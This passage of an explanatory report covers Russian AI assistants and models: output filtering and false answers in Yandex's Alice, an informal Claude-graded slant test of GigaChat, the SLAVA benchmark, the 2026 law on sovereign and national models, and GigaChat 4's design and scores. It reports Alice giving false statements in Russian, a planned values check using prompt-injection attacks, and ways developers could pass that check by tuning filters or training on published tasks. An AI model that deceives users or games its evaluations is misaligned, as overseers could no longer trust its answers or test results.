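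The likely cause is an output filter, as with Alice's earlier vanishing answers. The product can display words as the model writes them, but the filter may need a sentence or more to recognise a forbidden subject, and by then the user has begun to read.

For this question in English, then, the restriction came from the product around the model. The model could produce the correct answer, either from its weights or from retrieved web pages if the product had searched first. One recording cannot show how often this happens or whether the other English refusals had the same cause.

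It also does not explain the Russian answers, in which Alice made false statements that the filter did not remove. The falsehoods could come from Russian web pages in the training data, from fine-tuning, from hidden instructions that Yandex gives the model, or from search results. The full title of Samokhodskyi's opinion piece says the system has "been trained to lie", but a filter removing a true answer is not evidence of such training. His page on the method is more careful and describes the aim as "not to prove intent or infer causality".

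### An informal test of the GigaChat weights

Someone with access to the GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview weights ran a quick test in English and Russian, using 21 questions that Anthropic's model Claude had written on subjects sensitive in Russia, such as who started the war in Ukraine. GigaChat refused two questions in English and three in Russian. Claude also graded the replies, and judged three others in Russian to have a pro-Russian slant. For comparison, the tester put questions sensitive in China to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Claude found a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party in 19 of Qwen's English answers and 19 of its Chinese ones.

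The tester also ran both sets of questions on GPT-4o. Claude marked three of its Russian answers as pro-Russian, the same number as for GigaChat. On the Chinese subjects, Claude marked four of GPT-4o's English answers and nine of its Chinese answers as slanted. GPT-4o may be more slanted on China than on Russia, or the Chinese questions or their grading may have made a slanted verdict more likely. If the questions or grading had that effect, the gap between GigaChat's 3 and Qwen's 19 exaggerates the difference between the two models.

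This is weak evidence. Each of the 21 answers counts for nearly 5 percentage points. Claude both chose the questions and judged the replies, so any blind spot it has about Russia would affect the test twice. Slant is also harder to identify than refusal, and a different model or a person might have judged some answers differently.

GigaChat gave three slanted answers and Alice gave six, but this does not show that Sber's models are more honest than Yandex's, because the questions and graders differed. Alice is also a finished consumer product, while the tester ran GigaChat's bare weights, which had not yet gone through full preference training. The GigaChat app might answer the same 21 questions quite differently, and so might the weights of version 3.1.

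The refusals fit better with the Ghent count, in which about a third of GigaChat's Russian replies were canned refusals. The unfiltered preview refused only three of 21 questions chosen for their sensitivity. The versions and questions differ, but a lower refusal rate is roughly what one would expect if the filter caused most of GigaChat's refusals.

### Pressure at home

In the first quarter of 2026, Alice had a 67% share among AI services in Russia, compared with 29% for DeepSeek and 7% for ChatGPT. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people use several services. www1.ru reported these figures, which come from the analytics arm of the telecoms company Beeline, in *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026).

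Although Alice readily repeated official positions on the war, Mikhail Delyagin, a deputy in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, complained in April 2026 that it depicted Russians as evil. Medvedev and Fadeyev, by contrast, had attacked the assistant for saying nothing.

Respublica, however, reports that RANEPA, the presidential academy that trains Russian officials, ranked Alice first for "commitment to ideological sovereignty". The report is second-hand and gives no date, score or title for the ranking, so it is not enough to establish the result.

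The academy does have a benchmark with a similar purpose, called *SLAVA*. It contains about 14,000 questions on history, social studies, geography and political science. Chetvergov, Sharafetdinov and colleagues (2025) used it to rank 24 models, including versions of GigaChat. They argue that existing tests either avoid sensitive subjects or base their correct answers on the viewpoint of foreign researchers, and they hope SLAVA will contribute to "ideological sovereignty".

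But over 88% of the test's questions come from open collections for the Unified State Exam, such as one on which of four countries has a land border with Russia. Experts rated every question from 1 to 3 for how provocative it was. Even the published example from the top level, on who had imposed the most sanctions on Russia by 2024, has an uncontroversial answer: the United States and EU countries. A high score could therefore reflect knowledge of the school curriculum as much as loyalty to the state.

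The scoring compares each reply with a reference answer, mostly by looking for an exact match, so a refusal earns little or nothing.

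## Summer to December 2026: the law on sovereign models and the newest releases

Until the summer of 2026, no law set standards for language models themselves, though officials could complain about a chatbot's answers and prosecutors could invoke the wartime speech laws. Federal Law 243-FZ, which Putin signed on 26 July 2026, created two official statuses for large Russian models, "sovereign" and "national". To get either status, a developer must obtain confirmation that its model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". By the end of November, Yandex had released a model trained from scratch and Sber had released GigaChat 4.

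### The two statuses

The law covers only "large foundation models". These must have at least one billion parameters, serve as a basis for other software and suit many different tasks, according to the law firm Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). The threshold is so low that even Sber's small model, GigaChat 3 Lightning, has ten times as many parameters. The two statuses differ mainly in how much of other developers' work a model may contain.

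| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A Russian company under Russian control | The same |
| Data centres | In Russia, with a Russian owner | The same |
| Law and values | Official confirmation of compliance | The same |
| Development | The developer carries out every stage | The developer sets and changes the essential characteristics |
| Origin | The developer can reproduce the whole process, including training | Components may come from elsewhere, under an open-source licence |

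A company counts as Russian if the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without a second nationality controls more than 50% of the votes. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this leaves room for foreign minority partners. The developer of a sovereign model must also be able to reproduce its "matrix of initial coefficients", presumably the numbers from which training starts.

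In return, developers can get state support and easier access to data. They may also train these models on copyrighted works without the owner's consent, if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly accessible. The government can reserve sensitive uses, such as state information systems, for models with either status.

The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on copyright, the labelling of AI-generated content and the two statuses take effect on 1 March 2027, so no model could hold either status in December 2026. If the government reserves a sector for approved models, other models already in use there on 1 March 2027 may remain until 1 September 2032, as long as the data stays in Russia. The law makes violators liable, but the authorities had set no penalties when sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) appeared in August.

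The broader March draft covered the entire AI market and included a ban on cross-border AI services, a category of "trusted models", and rules on liability and on copyright in AI-generated works. A presidential council on civil legislation objected that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, and the drafters removed all these provisions. Without the ban, the law restricts foreign models only for uses that the government reserves for Russian ones.

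### The values check

The law leaves the procedure for checking values to the government. Under a plan that officials discussed with industry in July and August, the developer would test its own model, then submit the results with a description of the architecture and filters. An accredited laboratory would check some of the results and try to get round the model's restrictions with prompt injection (hiding hostile instructions in the input). The Ministry of Digital Development would make the final decision.

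Antipov (2026), in *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки*, reports that officials did not plan to draw up a new list of values because presidential decree 809 already contains one. He writes that the main unsolved problem is how to turn abstract ideas such as civic spirit, justice and historical memory into measurable criteria.

The ministry's draft rules from late November name a single examiner, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The independent channel TV Rain (Dozhd) found the draft on the government's portal for draft regulations. According to its report, *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026), developers would have to disclose their model's architecture and number of parameters, confirm that their servers are in Russia and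 give the institute unlimited API access. The institute would assess the model's answers using test tasks and reference data, partly with the help of other AI models. It would update and publish the tasks no more than once a year. The ministry wants the rules to take effect on 1 March 2027.

Because the institute would test through the API, a company might pass by adjusting its filter, without retraining the model. It could also train the model on the published tasks, and a pass would then be weak evidence of how the model answers other questions. Sber published three versions of its flagship between March and November 2026, so it could replace a model soon after that model was approved. Experts interviewed about the August plan wanted rules for retesting after updates.

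It is unclear how the institute would score a refusal. If it compares replies with reference answers, a model that refuses would probably lose points, as on the SLAVA benchmark. The check would then favour the official answer over silence, which Kraynov had considered Yandex's safest option in 2024. Putin's remarks suggest the same preference. Shortly before the draft appeared, he said that a model trained on "alien values" imperceptibly suggests them to people, and that Russia must therefore control the behaviour of its own models.

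### The case for the law and Kasperskaya's criticism

Supporters present the law mainly as industrial policy. According to its explanatory note, the law will speed up development and bring technological independence. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government wanted "to give Russian AI its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the Duma's committee on information policy, described a race between China, the United States and Russia.

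Natalya Kasperskaya, the president of the software company InfoWatch and a prominent lobbyist for the Russian IT industry, published a harsh review of the law. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), she called the law too declarative and said that it gave the government too much power and ignored security. She also said it lacked protections for citizens, such as a right to privacy and a right to opt out of AI, and predicted "the collapse of the domestic AI industry". In her view, the law mainly secures the monopoly of Sber and Yandex.

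Her complaint about government power is well founded, since the law leaves the values check, the list of reserved sectors and the award of the statuses to later decisions. Her point about security is only partly right, because developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documentation, although the law does not specify the measures. Whether the law protects a monopoly depends on how the government uses the two statuses. Smaller companies that adapt Chinese models can seek national status, but they would be excluded wherever the government admitted only sovereign models, because few Russian companies can afford to train a large model from scratch.

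### Which models would count as sovereign

GigaChat has the strongest claim to being a sovereign model. Sber trained it from scratch, and the state owns one share more than the required 50% of the company. The design of GigaChat 3 followed DeepSeek V3, and GigaChat 4 uses an attention method from the same Chinese company. This probably doesn't disqualify GigaChat, because eligibility depends on who developed the model and whether they can repeat the process, not on who invented the methods it uses.

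Yandex's position depends on the model. YandexGPT 5 Pro and Alice AI LLM started from Qwen weights, according to the company's documentation. Yandex can repeat its own training but not the training Alibaba used to create those weights, so neither model should qualify as sovereign. Both could qualify as national, since that status allows open-source components and Denuo gives Qwen as an example. The same applies to T-Bank's T-Pro and mobile operator MTS's Cotype, which also build on Qwen.

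Yandex's ownership may also raise a question, because the law firms' descriptions of the control test do not make clear whether the stakes of unrelated holders, such as the members of the consortium that owns Yandex, are added together.

In September 2026 Yandex released Alice AI Foundation LLM, which it said it had built from scratch without foreign components. The model could therefore count as sovereign as far as its origin is concerned. It has 80 billion parameters in total but uses only 3 billion at a time, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026) and Monakhova's *Яндекс открыл доступ к новой ИИ-модели Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026), although the opening summary of the CNews article describes all 80 billion as "active".

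Alice AI Foundation LLM is an experimental model that has only been pre-trained, so its release does not make the Alice assistant sovereign. Yandex is using it to develop a future reasoning model that is meant to run the assistant. When bne IntelliNews wrote in July that Russia had "next to nothing" in sovereign AI, GigaChat was the only main Russian model not based on Qwen. Yandex has since shown that it can train its own model, but one much smaller than the Qwen model behind Alice AI LLM.

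### GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4

Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra in early July 2026. It has 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active, and is about 40% smaller than version 3.1. It was the first GigaChat flagship that Sber trained with online reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers during training and learns from their scores. In Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, the model averaged 60.1 across 15 tests, compared with 46.2 for version 3.1 and 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. On the Russian benchmark MERA, however, it scored 67.3, down from 71.2 for version 3.1.

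GigaChat 4 followed on 26 November. It has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion for each token. Each specialised layer uses 8 of 256 experts per token, plus one that is always active. Sber raised the planned amount of pre-training text from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, according to *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* (Antipov, 2026). A single model can answer immediately or reason first, whereas version 3.5 needed separate models.

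GigaChat 4 can take in 1,048,576 tokens at once, four times as many as GigaChat 3.5. Sber says this equals 2,000 to 2,500 pages. Attention is the part of a language model that relates words to one another. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so long texts take a lot of time and memory to process. GigaChat 4 reduces both with two kinds of attention layer, which Faisal (2026) describes in *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*.

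48 layers use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. Each keeps a table of numbers, S, whose size stays the same however long the text is. For every token, the layer computes a key k, which works like an address, and a value v, the information to store there. In simplified form, it then updates the table like this:

S_new = α · (S_old − β · (S_old k) kᵀ) + β · v kᵀ

The term S_old k is what the table already holds at that address. The layer replaces some of it with the new value, and β controls how much. The factor α lets older contents fade. Because the table has a fixed size, it loses detail in a long text.

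The other 16 layers use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which can look up earlier passages directly. It selects the most relevant parts of the text and ignores the rest, so it needs much less computation than comparing everything. With this combination, the model can retrieve exact details while most of its layers use little computation.

Sber designed GigaChat 4 to work as an agent, a program that plans a task, uses tools and corrects its own mistakes. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release for Sber, says the model can work in the background for several hours and complete more than a hundred steps. In one test, it ported a Mario game to the Mac from the cartridge file, without the source code.

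The flagship has the permissive MIT licence, like GigaChat 3 Lightning, while a smaller version with 37 billion parameters has a more restrictive one. Sber's sample configuration for the flagship needs 16 Nvidia H100 chips even when the model is compressed.

### How far behind GigaChat 4 is

Sber's tests give very different impressions of the model's ability:

| Test | Task | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek 4.1 |
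|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 80.89% | No score reported |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Working through a command line | 71.26% | 61.80% |
| HLE | Difficult academic questions | 23.91% | 43.42% |
| DeepSWE | Long software engineering tasks | 35.40% | 74.34% (V4.1 Flash) |

The SWE-bench score would have been impressive a year earlier. But in February 2026 OpenAI judged the test no longer useful, partly because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data. GigaChat 4 scored almost the same, 80.82%, without reasoning first. This could mean it had memorized some solutions, although an agent that can run code and try again may not need much separate reasoning.

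The comparison with the previous version also depends on the test set-up. Antipov reports that GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scored 64.70% on SWE-bench and 30.30% on Terminal-Bench, but its July model card lists 42.6% and 13.48%. The higher figures may come from the separate reasoning version or from different test software.

DeepSWE is a better test of the long tasks for which Sber advertises GigaChat 4, and DeepSeek's model scored more than twice as high on it. Size does not explain the difference, since the base model of DeepSeek's earlier V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, well under half as many as GigaChat 4. On Terminal-Bench, GigaChat 4 beat DeepSeek and almost matched the Chinese GLM-5.3 (71.67%), but the model from the French company Mistral reached 77.78%.

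Sber left American models out of these comparisons, along with Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, which Faisal places at the top of the open-weight field. No test has run GigaChat 4 and the current American models under the same conditions, so the gap between them can't be quantified. It is probably at least as large as GigaChat 4's gap to DeepSeek on DeepSWE.

Russian companies have far less money and hardware than American ones. In July, bne IntelliNews put the combined AI hardware budget of all Russian companies at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, compared with at least $635 billion in planned capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2026. The American figure is more than 250 times as high, though it also includes buildings and other investments. One xAI campus near Memphis was already running at 1.3 gigawatts, about as much as all Russian data centres (1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts). Around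 Moscow, where most Russian AI developers work, utilities were refusing to connect new data centres for lack of grid capacity.

Sanctions also make chips hard to obtain. Russian companies long relied on grey-market imports of Nvidia hardware, but those imports shrank from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe. Russia does not expect its own Baikal accelerators until about 2029 or 2030. American export controls restrict Chinese developers too, so sanctions alone cannot explain why Sber trails DeepSeek. But China makes its own AI chips, and its manufacturers serve domestic customers first, so Russian buyers wait years.

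### Chinese models in Russia and Sber's offer abroad

Russian businesses can also use Chinese models through domestic cloud services. On the day Sber presented GigaChat 4, the cloud company MWS announced that it had added DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to its catalogue, according to CNews' *В GPT Model Hub от MWS Cloud стала доступна DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). That model clearly beat GigaChat 4 on DeepSWE. On Yandex's cloud platform, the company's own models handled 54% of tokens in the first half of 2026, and other developers' models handled the rest. The 54% may include models that started from Qwen weights.

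Sber also offers sovereign AI to other states. The MIT licence suits this offer because it lets a foreign government run GigaChat 4 on its own servers, though any political tendencies in the weights would remain until the government trained them out. US sanctions on Sber limit the market, and Faisal advises anyone in the United States to check the rules before downloading the model.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how GigaChat 4 or Alice AI Foundation LLM answers political questions, and the earlier results for GigaChat 3 and Alice do not establish how the newer models behave. Researchers could test GigaChat 4 themselves, because Sber released its base version and intermediate training checkpoints along with the final weights.
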